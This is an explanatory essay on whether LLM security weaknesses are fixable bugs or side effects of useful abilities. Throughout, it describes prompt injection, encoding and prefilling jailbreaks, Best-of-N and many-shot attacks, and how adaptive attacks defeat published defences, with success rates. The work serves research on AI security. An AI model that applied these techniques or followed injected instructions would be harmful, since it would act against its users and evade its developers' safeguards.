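# Fixable Flaws and Weaknesses That Come with Ability in AI Models

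## Two kinds of weakness in AI models

Large language models, the AI models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have security weaknesses. People keep finding inputs that make a model reveal information its developer meant it to withhold, or that make an assistant with access to someone's mailbox act against that person. Developers can fix some of these weaknesses through training without making the model less useful. Others seem to follow from abilities people want, such as learning a task from a few examples or following instructions in plain English. Weaknesses of this second kind may call for safeguards around the model, or for not using a model for the job at all.

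A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes how likely each possible next token is. It writes by choosing one, adding it to the text and repeating the process. In pretraining, the first stage of building a model, the developer runs it over an enormous collection of text, much of it from the internet, and adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to improve its predictions. Most of the model's knowledge and skill comes from this stage, but so do many behaviors the developer didn't intend. In *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) list stereotyped output, leaked private information and advice on illegal activities among the failings of a model that has only been pretrained.

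Safety training comes afterwards and teaches the model to refuse or avoid harmful behaviour. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) breaks into three steps. First, people compare samples of the model's output and mark the ones they prefer. Next, a second model, the reward model, learns to predict those judgements. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model's weights to maximise the average of *r*(*x*) + *λ* over its outputs *x*, where *r*(*x*) is the reward model's score and *λ* is a correction, for example a penalty for drifting too far from the earlier model. This formula rewards outputs and includes nothing that deletes knowledge from the weights, so a harmful skill can survive safety training while the model becomes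 less inclined to show it. Anwar and colleagues interpret the evidence this way, since jailbreaks get round the effects of safety training and further training on bad data easily reverses them.

A trained model works from a prompt, which is everything it reads before it answers. A prompt usually contains standing instructions from the developer, the user's question, the conversation so far, and any documents or web pages that the surrounding software has fetched. All of this text reaches the model as a single sequence of tokens. Models can pick up a task or a pattern from the prompt with no change to their weights, which researchers call in-context learning.

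Companies commonly add classifiers, which are separate and usually smaller models that screen inputs or outputs and block some of them. A false positive occurs when a safeguard blocks a harmless request. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent, and a universal jailbreak is a single method that unlocks a wide range of blocked behaviour. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material the model will read, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. David C's article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's AI system to approve it for interview.

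### Bugs and patches in ordinary software

Security engineers use more precise terms for weaknesses than the everyday word "bug". *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) defines a vulnerability as any set of conditions or behaviours that lets someone violate a written or unwritten security policy. The definition comes from the CERT Coordination Center, a US organisation that handles reports of security holes. In the paper, a fix removes the vulnerable code, usually through a patch, or retires the system. A mitigation leaves the code in place but makes it harder to exploit, for example by filtering traffic. *Avoiding the Top 10 Security Flaws* (Arce, Clark-Fisher and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes a bug, which is a mistake in the code, from a flaw, which is a mistake in the design. One of its ten flaws is letting data and instructions mix in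 the same string of text.

SQL injection is the textbook case of that flaw. When a website builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, a visitor can type part of a command and the database will run it. The fix is a parameterised query, which keeps the visitor's text separate from the command so that the database cannot treat the text as a command, whatever it contains. This one design change prevents the whole class of attack, and the website still does everything it did before. The fix took a decade of breaches to spread, David C notes, but SQL injection is now rare in websites.

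Spring and colleagues sort weaknesses by level: a bad configuration, a fault in one implementation, a fault in a protocol that many programs implement, and a fault in the underlying algorithm. Every program that correctly follows a faulty protocol inherits the fault. Under the scheme that numbers publicly known vulnerabilities, a protocol gets one shared number only if there is no secure way to use it. That comes close to the idea of a weakness that comes with an ability, but the weakness may belong to one method rather than to the ability itself. For example, MD5, a method for computing short fingerprints of files, is broken as an algorithm, so every correct MD5 program is broken too. Fingerprinting files does not require MD5, however, and engineers moved to other algorithms.

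Engineers have also had to live with some weaknesses. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, cite Spectre, a class of vulnerabilities in modern processors, and the Border Gateway Protocol, which routes traffic across the internet and is insecure by design but too entrenched to replace. Spectre exploits the way processors save time by doing work in advance on a guess, so fully fixing it would make them slower. In such cases the industry patches known exploits, makes attacks harder to carry out and layers several defences. Sinha and colleagues recommend the same for AI.

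The idea of patching carries over only partly to AI models, according to Musser, Lohn and colleagues (2023), whose *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* reports on a workshop of security experts, lawyers and officials. A model has no faulty line of code to replace. Patching it may require expensive retraining, may make it worse on ordinary inputs, and may not be feasible at all. Musser and colleagues expect organisations to leave more systems running with known weaknesses as a result.

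### A definition

The terms "bug-like vulnerability" and "capability-entailed vulnerability" are not standard. The definition below is reconstructed from several papers that draw the distinction less precisely.

An attacker has a budget *b*, which covers time, money, number of attempts and kind of access. Let *u*(*m*) be the score of a model *m* on a fixed set of useful tasks, and *s*(*m*, *b*) the highest success rate that any attack within the budget can reach against it. Let *u*₀ be the score of the model now in use, and *ε* the highest attack success rate its owner can tolerate. The weakness is bug-like if some model *m* does at least as well on the tasks as the current one, *u*(*m*) ≥ *u*₀, and keeps the attacker's success rate tolerable, *s*(*m*, *b*) ≤ *ε*. It is capability-entailed if no such model exists.

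Taken to the letter, this leaves nothing in between, and a safeguard that costs a hair's breadth of usefulness would turn a bug into a capability-entailed weakness. So it helps to ask for the price:

*p* = *u*₀ − max *u*(*m*), with the maximum taken over all models for which *s*(*m*, *b*) ≤ *ε*.

If *p* is zero or less, the weakness is bug-like. If *p* is positive but the best resistant model still has the ability in question, developers can remove the weakness only by making the model less useful, and someone has to decide whether that trade is worthwhile. The label "capability-entailed" is best kept for weaknesses where every model that resists the attack has lost the ability.

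The definition covers all possible models, including those nobody has built. One model that keeps its score and withstands the attack is therefore enough to show that a weakness was bug-like. Showing the opposite would take an argument covering every possible model, however many defences had failed. For example, Sinha and colleagues observe that more than a decade of study has brought little progress on adversarial examples in image recognition, which are pictures with tiny alterations that make a classifier mislabel them. This is good reason to think a fix is hard to find, but it does not prove that none exists.

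Whether a weakness is fixable or comes with ability depends as much on the choice of tasks as on the model. Anwar and colleagues raise the possibility of "savant" models that excel in some fields and are deliberately ignorant in others. A savant that plans train journeys loses nothing by being ignorant of biology, but one meant to help in a biology laboratory would be much less useful, so the same weakness moves from the first category to the second. The attacker's resources and access matter too, since a person who has downloaded the weights can retrain the model and a person typing into a chat window can't. The word "attack" also needs a definition. Musser and colleagues mention people who wear sunglasses in front of a face-recognition camera, who may be evading it or may just be out on a sunny day.

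The definition applies to the model alone. Sinha and colleagues point out that engineers can build a secure system from insecure components if they surround those components with the right controls. A system whose model has a capability-entailed weakness can therefore still be secure.

### The same idea under other names

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives an early and unusually exact version of the distinction for image classifiers. It defines a feature as any function *f* that maps a picture *x* to a number. With two classes labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if *y*·*f*(*x*) is positive on average, meaning it tends to point to the right class. It is robust if that average does not turn negative even when an adversary picks the worst small alteration for every picture. Some features are useful but not robust.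 They help the classifier on ordinary pictures, but an attacker can flip them with changes that people cannot see.

Ilyas and colleagues showed that such features exist by altering each training picture slightly until a standard classifier mistook it for another class, then relabelling it as that class. To a person, the new labels look wrong. But a new classifier trained on these pictures did well on the original test set. The alterations must have carried real information about the classes, so at least some adversarial examples exploit the same features that make the classifier accurate.

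Features of the data explain some adversarial examples, but not all. Ilyas and colleagues themselves mention a counterexample by the computer scientist Preetum Nakkiran, and in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) set out to measure how many examples features don't explain. For each classifier they attacked, they trained four more that differed only in their random starting point. If an altered picture also changes the output of those four, the attack has manipulated a feature of the data that all of them learned. If it fools only the classifier under attack, it has exploited a flaw specific to that classifier's weights, which Crawford and colleagues call an adversarial bug.

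The two kinds of weakness behave differently. Pictures from an ordinary attack kept their false label about 95% of the time after random flips, crops and colour shifts. Pictures built not to fool the other classifiers returned to the correct label about 86% of the time. Adversarial training, which trains a classifier on attacks against itself, protected very well against the bugs but failed once the alterations were strong enough to change useful features. Crawford and colleagues add that the two kinds probably lie on a spectrum, which fits a definition based on how much ability is lost by removing a weakness better than one with two separate categories.

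(None of this makes adversarial examples inescapable, by the way. People recognise the altered pictures without trouble, so recognising a frog does not require features that break so easily. Present classifiers rely on them because ordinary training rewards accuracy from any source.)

Casper and colleagues divide the problems of using RLHF on language models into "tractable" and "fundamental" ones. A problem is fundamental if developers could overcome it only by using a method other than RLHF, so it might go away under a different method. They call the distinction soft. For example, they class careless mistakes by human raters as tractable because better working conditions reduce them, even though nothing will eliminate them entirely.

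*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (Huang, Ruan and colleagues, 2023) sorts weaknesses into inherent issues, attacks and unintended bugs. Inherent issues are ones that the models cannot readily solve, though more data and new training methods may gradually reduce them. Unintended bugs, such as the accidental exposure of users' information, are oversights that developers could fix with better training data or a carefully designed interface. These categories only partly match the distinction between capability-entailed and bug-like weaknesses. Prompt injection is classed as an attack, a category based on who causes the problem rather than whether anyone can remove it. The inherent issues include energy use and plain factual error, which no useful ability entails. They also include reasoning errors, illustrated with a riddle that asks who Alice is to Eve if Adam's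 wife is Eve and his daughter is Alice. In August 2023, four of the five chatbots listed answered "granddaughter", while GPT-4 answered correctly. Since a stronger model could already solve one of the examples, "inherent" in this taxonomy describes the state of the technology when the survey was written.

### What "entailed" can mean

People who call a weakness unavoidable may mean that it is logically unavoidable, because a harmful act sometimes requires the same skill as a useful one. Finding a security hole takes the same skill whether the goal is to fix it or exploit it, so no training method can remove one ability and keep the other. Training can still affect when the model uses the skill. A model might help a system's owner and refuse an attacker if something in the prompt identifies the attacker, but the attacker writes much of the prompt and has every reason to leave that information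 out.

More often the claim is about how developers build and train present models. David C's account of prompt injection is an example. A database treats commands and data differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token, and every defence tries to add a boundary between instructions and data that the technology lacks. David C calls such a model "inherently confusable" and thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection. This forecast is about language models as engineers now make them. A human secretary can usually read out a letter full of orders without carrying any of them out, so it is possible in principle to read instructions without obeying them. Wei and colleagues (2023) blame jailbreaks on conflicting training goals and on safety training that covers less ground than pretraining, and this explanation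 also concerns how developers train models today.

The weakest claim is that a resistant model may be possible but impractical, because training it would take too much computing power or because it would refuse so many harmless requests that customers would leave. These problems shrink as methods improve, so a weakness that is "entailed" in this sense today may not be later. Anwar and colleagues find the evidence mixed on how deep the conflict between safety and performance goes. Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method that trains a model on feedback from another AI guided by written principles, improved on standard RLHF in both harmlessness and helpfulness. But they also cite work by Millière and by Wolf and colleagues, who argue that a safe model may have to give up a significant part of its performance. Results like Constitutional AI's show that earlier models gave up more performance for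 safety than they needed to, but leave open whether a model can be safe without giving up any.

### What "patched" can mean

Developers also use "patched" for achievements of very different size.

- A patch may stop one prompt. Blocking a known phrase, such as an order to disregard earlier instructions, does this and little else. David C warns against relying on it, because there are endless ways to rephrase an attack. It is cheap, and it catches people who copy prompts from the internet.
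- It may stop one technique. A developer collects examples of an attack and trains the model to refuse them, which takes computing power and may bring refusals of harmless requests that look similar.
- It may stop a whole class. Parameterised queries do this for SQL injection, at almost no cost to the website. Nobody has an equivalent for prompt injection.
- Or it may contain the damage from outside and leave the model as it was. David C passes on a simple rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. An assistant that reads emails from strangers would then have no access to tools that a stranger should not control. The cost is that the assistant can do less.

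In Spring and colleagues' terms, containment is a mitigation, and only removing a whole class of weaknesses counts as a fix for that class.

In *Position*, Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) focus on what a patch leaves behind and argue that developers should treat capability control as a goal separate from alignment. Alignment means getting a model to follow human intentions and values, and it depends on context. An answer that suits a classroom may be wrong elsewhere, and attackers exploit this by presenting harmful requests as teaching. Capability control, as they define it, sets hard limits that hold in every context, even when someone is trying to get round them. Their example of something a model should never give is detailed guidance on making a human pathogen more lethal. They would place controls on the training data, on the weights and on the system around the model,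 since each has gaps that the others may cover.

Suppressing a capability is different from removing it. Training on refusals and on human preferences mostly suppresses a capability, leaving it in the weights, where an attacker can look for it. Filtering the training data and "unlearning" (further training meant to erase particular knowledge) are meant to remove the capability, but removal is unreliable. Several studies have found that unlearned knowledge left traces and later came back.

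One objection is that knowledge in a large model is too spread out and interconnected for anyone to remove only the dangerous part. Siddiqui and colleagues largely accept this. Virology helps people make both vaccines and pathogens, and they describe a fundamental conflict between safety and usefulness. They still think it is worth making attacks require more resources, because most realistic attackers have limited means. This is sensible, and it amounts to choosing a smaller budget *b*. A weakness that is bug-like against an amateur may be capability-entailed against a well-funded laboratory, in which case the controls only imperfectly achieve the aim of a hard limit "regardless of context".

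### Four tests

Nobody can examine every possible model, so we have to judge a weakness by its symptoms. Four questions help, though the answer to each can be misleading.

If a weakness is part of an ability, models with more of that ability should be more exposed to attack, or at least no less. There is no particular reason for a bug to get worse as ability grows. Comparing models can mislead, however, because a stronger model may also have had more safety training, which would make it less exposed. The result also depends on what counts as a successful attack. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the jailbreak tax, the drop in performance that a jailbreak causes, and found that it shrinks from 33.1% in Claude Haiku 4.5 to 7.7% in the more capable Claude Opus 4.6. The tax measures how much ability an attacker gets from a jailbroken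 model, not how often jailbreaks work.

Safety training can slow an attack or only delay it. The difference shows up in a curve of the attacker's success against the attacker's effort, such as the number of attempts or the length of the prompt. Training slows the attack if it flattens the curve, so that each further gain takes more effort than before. It only delays the attack if it shifts the curve to the right, so that the attack takes more effort to start working but then improves as fast as ever. A delay is still useful if the attack then needs more effort than attackers can manage or a longer prompt than the system accepts. But it suggests that the mechanism behind the attack is intact, and a later model that accepts longer prompts may lose all the protection the training provided. Distinguishing the two cases requires testing at more than one level of effort.

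When harmful and harmless requests call on the same skill, a safeguard that blocks more of the harmful ones tends to block more of the harmless ones too. Siddiqui and colleagues conjecture that most of the performance lost in current safety training comes from restricting capabilities, and little from teaching models to follow human intentions. Their evidence is that models refuse innocent requests. This is weak support because, as they acknowledge, developers usually train for both goals at once, which makes it hard to tell which one reduced performance. A crude filter also produces false positives even against a simple bug, so when one fix has a high false positive rate, another may have a much lower one.

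One way to test a fix is to check whether the weakness returns in another form. A database with parameterised queries does not become injectable again when the attacker changes the wording, but fixes to AI models often fail this test. Siddiqui and colleagues report that adversarially trained models can remain open to attacks that differ only in minor settings from those used in training. A model may also use its general reasoning to recover a deleted capability from harmless facts that the deletion left in place. The first failure can be explained by a patch that was too narrow, and broader training might fix it. The second depends on general reasoning, which makes the model useful and which no developer wants to remove.

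## Flaws that training removes, and why new ones appear

Safety training covers far fewer kinds of text than pretraining does. For example, large models have learned to follow instructions written in Base64, a standard way of writing any data as letters and digits. Few people preparing examples for safety training would think to write harmful requests that way, so a model may never have been trained to refuse one. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) calls this mismatched generalization, meaning that the model's abilities extend to inputs its safety training doesn't cover. Morse code, odd spellings and translation into other languages can have the same effect.

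In spring 2023 Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo on 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety tests. They sent each request unchanged and in 29 altered forms, and graded the answers by hand. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 3% of the unchanged requests, and Claude gave none. When the request and answer were both encoded in Base64, GPT-4 gave harmful answers 34% of the time and Claude 38%.

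This gap looks like a fixable flaw. A model that can decode a request has what it needs to recognise that the request is harmful, and no useful task depends on treating the request differently in Base64. Training on harmful requests in Base64 should close the gap without making the model much less useful, but it would stop only that one technique. To stop all techniques of this kind, safety training would have to generalise as widely as the model's other abilities.

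Claude v1.3 is an example of a narrow patch. Anthropic appears to have trained it to refuse harmful role play, and every role-play attack failed. But the model also refused a harmless request presented in the same way, and for each of the 32 requests, at least one of the other attacks still worked.

### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta, began 96% of its answers to harmful test requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that these openings accounted for most of the model's safety. The version of Llama-2 that had only been through pretraining gave harmful answers to 69% of the requests. When they forced its answers to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2%. The model had learned in pretraining that text that opens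 with a refusal usually continues as one.

Safety training can therefore succeed on ordinary tests by changing little more than the opening. Write *h* for a harmful answer to a request *x*, and *h*₁ for its first token. Then

P(*h* | *x*) = P(*h*₁ | *x*) × P(rest of *h* | *x*, *h*₁).

Training can bring this product close to zero by shrinking only the first factor, the probability of the first token. Once that token is in place, the rest of the harmful answer is as likely as it was before training. Attackers can supply the token themselves wherever an interface lets users write the start of the model's answer, a feature called prefilling.

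Ordinary training data doesn't teach a model to stop once it has begun a harmful answer, because people who write example answers don't start helping with a crime and then break off to refuse. Reinforcement learning scores only the model's own answers, and once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening to learn from.

Qi and colleagues wrote 256 of the missing examples, in which a refusal follows up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. They trained the chat model on these together with ordinary requests that kept its other behaviour stable. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded before and after this training. Where it gives two figures, they come from two sets of test requests.

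| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker supplies the first 5 tokens of the answer | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Attacker supplies the first 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Attacker adds an optimised string of characters | 36.5%, 65.6% | 18.4%, 19.0% |
| Attacker varies the settings for choosing tokens | 54.9%, 84.3% | 11.3%, 1.0% |

In a standard comparison with an older model, judges preferred the model's answers 51.8% of the time before retraining and 49.5% after. Training the model to resist prefilling therefore lowered its score on this measure by at most about two points, and a better method might avoid the loss entirely.

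The optimised strings look like gibberish. A program changes their characters step by step until the model is likely to begin its reply by agreeing, so the strings exploit the same shallow refusals. Almost a fifth of these attacks still worked when refusals were made deeper, which suggests another cause. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) calls it lack of robustness, meaning that safety training covers the topic but with too few examples for the refusal to survive small changes in the input.

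Later work supports the view that shallow refusal is a defect of training. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested staged training on three models. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of a harmful answer, this training suppressed the harmful text 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method did. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examined the model's internal activity partway through an answer. After the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn were inserted, this activity clearly signaled whether the text so far was harmful, and the signal grew stronger as the answer went on. So the information needed for a refusal is present even while the model is writing something harmful.

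None of this protects a model from someone who can retrain it. Six steps of further training on harmful examples raised the original Llama chat model's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the version with deeper refusals remained vulnerable too. Qi and colleagues got much better results by restricting how far further training could change the first five tokens, but this only helps companies that run the training for their customers.

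### Competing objectives

The other cause Wei and colleagues identify is a conflict between goals. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt in which refusing would go against the first two. One of their attacks told the model to begin its answer with an enthusiastic phrase. It worked on GPT-4 for 22% of requests, but for only 6% when the phrase was a plain greeting. Another, which banned the words that refusals usually contain, worked for 25% of requests, and for none when the rules encouraged an apology instead. Combining such tricks with Base64 and a few others worked for 94% of requests on GPT-4 and 81% on Claude.

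Wei and colleagues argue that more data and larger models will not solve either problem. RLHF penalizes drift from the original model, so safety has to compete with plausible continuation at any model size. Larger models also have more abilities for safety training to cover. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not understand Base64, but GPT-4 could, which made it vulnerable to harmful requests encoded that way.

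The retrained Llama model is evidence against part of this argument. Its developers kept the usual order of pretraining followed by safety training, yet a few hundred examples taught it to refuse even when a harmful continuation was the more natural text. That part of the conflict looks like a bug, and the right kind of data largely fixes it. The argument is more convincing as a claim about adding more of the same data.

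Obeying instructions is harder to classify. Users need models that follow rules about wording and format. A model could generally follow such rules and still refuse harmful requests, provided it can tell which requests are harmful. Three models from 2023 are weak evidence about the effect of size, and role-play attacks worked better on the smallest of them.

### Bugs or features in image classifiers

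Optimised strings resemble the altered pictures that fool image classifiers, and researchers have argued since 2019 over whether those pictures exploit bugs. In the strictest version of their experiment with relabelled pictures, Ilyas and colleagues gave all altered pictures of a given class the same wrong label. A classifier trained on these pictures still labelled 43.7% of ordinary test pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten classes and 95.3% for normal training. They also rebuilt the training pictures to contain mainly the features that a robust classifier uses. Ordinary training on these produced a fairly robust classifier, so the weakness to altered pictures came at least partly from the data.

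Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, objected that faint traces of robust features could explain part of the result. In the version with randomly chosen labels, these traces accounted for at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy. The objection applies less to the strict version, because its robust features point to the wrong class and would lower accuracy.

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built altered pictures that fooled one classifier while ten others still labelled them correctly. They fooled a newly trained classifier only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for a standard attack, and a classifier trained on them learned almost nothing about ordinary pictures. Nakkiran also designed a task with no fragile features, in which a network had to tell black images from white ones after training on data with a tenth of the labels wrong. A robust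 solution exists, but a network trained until it had memorised the wrong labels failed after a tiny change to the image. This is a clear example of a bug, because stopping the training early avoided it.

In their reply, Ilyas and colleagues accepted that such bugs exist and said they had never claimed otherwise. They argued that fixing every bug would not stop the attacks on useful features. The two sides were largely describing different attacks, which fits the mixture that Crawford and colleagues measured in 2026.

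*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) offers a newer explanation, which bears on what a model might lose when the flaw is fixed. It attributes adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity. When there are more features than dimensions, the directions cannot all be at right angles, so activating one feature slightly activates others. An attacker who raises feature *i* by a small amount *δᵢ* adds *δᵢεᵢ* to a target feature, where *εᵢ* measures how much the two overlap. Each contribution is negligible, but the sum over many features can be large.

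They tested this on small networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 neurons and then reconstruct them. Networks that packed in more features were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training made networks pack in fewer. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, they could measure superposition only indirectly, but the robust versions again appeared to have less of it. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also links attacks to the overlap between features.

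If robustness requires less overlap, a network of a given size has to give up some features to become more robust. A larger network might keep those features by using more computing power. The tradeoff may also be less severe than it looks, since some of the small networks were more robust than expected from their amount of superposition. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some ways of arranging the features are safer than others.

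### Attackers who keep trying

Even if developers can fix every flaw they find, attackers may never run out of new ones. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, tested a crude way to find them. They randomly scrambled letters, changed capitals and added typing errors in 159 harmful requests, and sent new variations of each request until the model gave a harmful answer or they reached 10,000 attempts. People checked the apparent successes. The method worked for 89% of the requests on GPT-4o and 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although Sonnet had answered only 0.6% of them when asked once in plain text. A run of up to 100 attempts per request on GPT-4o cost $9 and worked for half of the requests.

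Blocking the successful variations would do little to stop the attack. Resending one produced a harmful answer only about 20% of the time, so each success depended a lot on chance. The attack also relies on the model's useful ability to understand badly garbled requests.

If *S* is the share of requests that have succeeded after *N* attempts, the results roughly follow a power law:

−log *S* = *aN*^(−*b*).

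As *N* grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero and *S* approaches 100%. The success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 41% after 100 attempts and 78% after 10,000, which gives a *b* of about 0.28. Extending the curve to 100,000 attempts would give roughly 88%. Hughes and colleagues made similar forecasts from the first 1,000 attempts, and their predictions for the full run were off by 4.6 percentage points on average. Attacks that fill the prompt with examples also follow power laws.

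Many of the models had similar values of *b* but very different values of *a*. The more resistant models therefore mostly delay an attack rather than slow it. The delay can still be substantial. When *b* is 0.28, doubling *a* means an attacker needs about 12 times as many attempts.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, offers an explanation and disputes the fixed exponent. If each attempt at a request succeeds with probability *q*, the chance that *N* attempts all fail is (1 − *q*)^*N*, which falls exponentially. But requests differ widely. The easy ones succeed early, the hard ones remain, and the average failure rate falls more slowly than it does for any single request. In Biroli's model, the chance that one attempt succeeds is

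*q* = e^(−*α* − *η*/*T*),

where *α* is a barrier specific to the request, *η* is a further barrier that varies at random with each variation, and *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses tokens. Five numbers describe how the barriers are distributed for a given model.

This predicts an exponent that rises slowly with *N*, so persistent attackers succeed more often than a fixed power law predicts. Biroli used up to 100 variations per request to predict the failure rates of two Qwen models after as many as 10,000. The typical error was a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for a rival method by Feng and colleagues that assumes an exact power law. The tests covered five open models with at most nine billion weights. Most of the tests added noise directly to the model's internal representation of the prompt, which someone typing into a chat window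 cannot do. Automatic judges also differed on what counted as harmful, though the same pattern appeared with a stricter judge.

Training builds the barriers. A Qwen model that had only been through pretraining gave unsafe answers to a typical variation about half the time, and the barrier *α* was on average almost four times as high in the chat version. But enough attempts will get past a barrier of any height. To keep the chance of any success below 1% over 10,000 independent attempts, a model would have to fail no more than about once in a million attempts. A company may find it easier to limit the attempts by watching for repeated requests and closing accounts.

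### Published defences against adaptive attackers

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who learn from failed attempts, rather than varying their inputs at random. Its automatic attacks repeatedly proposed inputs, scored the results and used the scores to choose the next inputs. Some used gradients, which indicate how a change to the input would affect the output. Others used reinforcement learning, or a search in which a language model rewrote the most promising attempts. More than 500 people also tried to break defences in an online competition. The original papers had reported near-zero attack success rates for most of the 12 defences.

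| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Mark trusted text or repeat the user's request | above 95% |
| RPO | Adds optimised wording to the prompt | 96–98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains on attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains on attacks | every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | above 90% |
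| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input disrupts a secret test task | every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Training on a fixed collection of attacks did not protect models against new ones. Circuit Breakers limited random variation to a 52% success rate in tests by Hughes and colleagues, but gave no protection against an attacker using reinforcement learning. Generating new attacks throughout training may help, since it has made image classifiers meaningfully more robust, though only against the kinds of attack used.

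The detectors' failure looks less like a bug, because many of the inputs that got past them contained nothing obviously harmful. Nasr and colleagues say the detectors could not catch these inputs without many more false positives.

Nasr and colleagues gave attackers plenty of computing power and, against the detectors, access to confidence scores, because they wanted to learn whether a defence could be broken. They did not measure the resources this would take. Automatic attacks remain slow. One well-known method makes 256,000 queries to find a single 20-token string. On a selected set of scenarios in the study, the automatic search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together succeeded in every one.

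### A known flaw left open

Some flaws persist because the developer has not fixed them. In May 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model with openly available weights, on requests about cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) report in *Security Stress Test* that the model refused every direct request. But a jailbreak posted on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, worked unchanged on every request and took about 15 minutes of effort. Prefilling the answer with a fake safety check worked 99.6% of the time, two years after Qi and colleagues had published a method that needs few resources and makes prefilling much less effective.

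Struppek and colleagues conclude that any changes DeepSeek made to the model's safeguards failed to address a publicly known attack. According to *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, FAR.AI's account of its own work, OpenAI and Google did fix some of the problems FAR.AI reported in GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but many others still have no technical solution. DeepSeek can put better safeguards around its own service and into later models, but it can't patch the copies of V4-Pro that people have already downloaded.

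## Learning from examples in the prompt

If a prompt contains a few English sentences with their French translations and ends with an untranslated English sentence, a large language model will usually translate it without being told to. This ability, called in-context learning, is a large part of what makes language models useful, because developers previously had to train a separate model for each such task. But a model may also pick up harmful behaviour from examples in a prompt in the same way.

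### Millière's argument

Millière (2023), in *The Alignment Problem in Context*, argues that this makes jailbreaks very hard to prevent. The argument has four premises:

1. Language models owe much of their usefulness to in-context learning.
2. In-context learning works much like further training. Studies of simplified models suggest that a network processing a list of examples carries out something close to gradient descent, the step-by-step reduction of error that adjusts the weights in ordinary training. The effect lasts only as long as the examples remain in the prompt.
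3. Safety training suppresses harmful abilities without erasing them. Millière cites an experiment in which further training on about 100 harmful questions and answers brought them back.
4. A prompt full of harmful examples can therefore undo safety training much as further training would. Models that accept longer prompts give an attacker more room to do it.

Millière concludes that developers cannot make language models robustly safe without severely reducing the models' abilities. Standing instructions from the developer don't solve this problem, because they also work through in-context learning.

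The comparison with gradient descent is the least certain part. Millière acknowledges that most of the evidence for it came from toy models, and the comparison doesn't obviously cover jailbreaks that contain no examples. For those, Millière only hypothesizes that certain wording immediately switches the model to a different objective.

The premises also don't support the conclusion that every defence would damage in-context learning. They support only the claim that these attacks use it. A model might learn translation from examples and still ignore examples of an assistant explaining how to build a weapon. The weakness is capability-entailed only if no model can learn selectively in this way. Millière allows that the link might be accidental and disappear in larger models, but saw no compelling evidence of that in 2023.

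### Many-shot jailbreaking

The best-known test of the idea is *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024). In this attack, the real request follows a long series of invented exchanges, called shots, in which an assistant answers harmful questions. Earlier studies had tried a handful of shots, but during 2023 the longest prompts that models could accept grew from about 4,000 tokens to 10 million, which made room for hundreds of shots.

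Anil and colleagues tested Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, and ran most of their experiments on Claude. For requests involving violence, hate or deception, the attack never worked on Claude with five shots but worked consistently with 256. The share of harmful answers was still rising when the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens. On yes-or-no questions that test for traits such as psychopathy, about 128 shots were enough to make all five models give the harmful answers.

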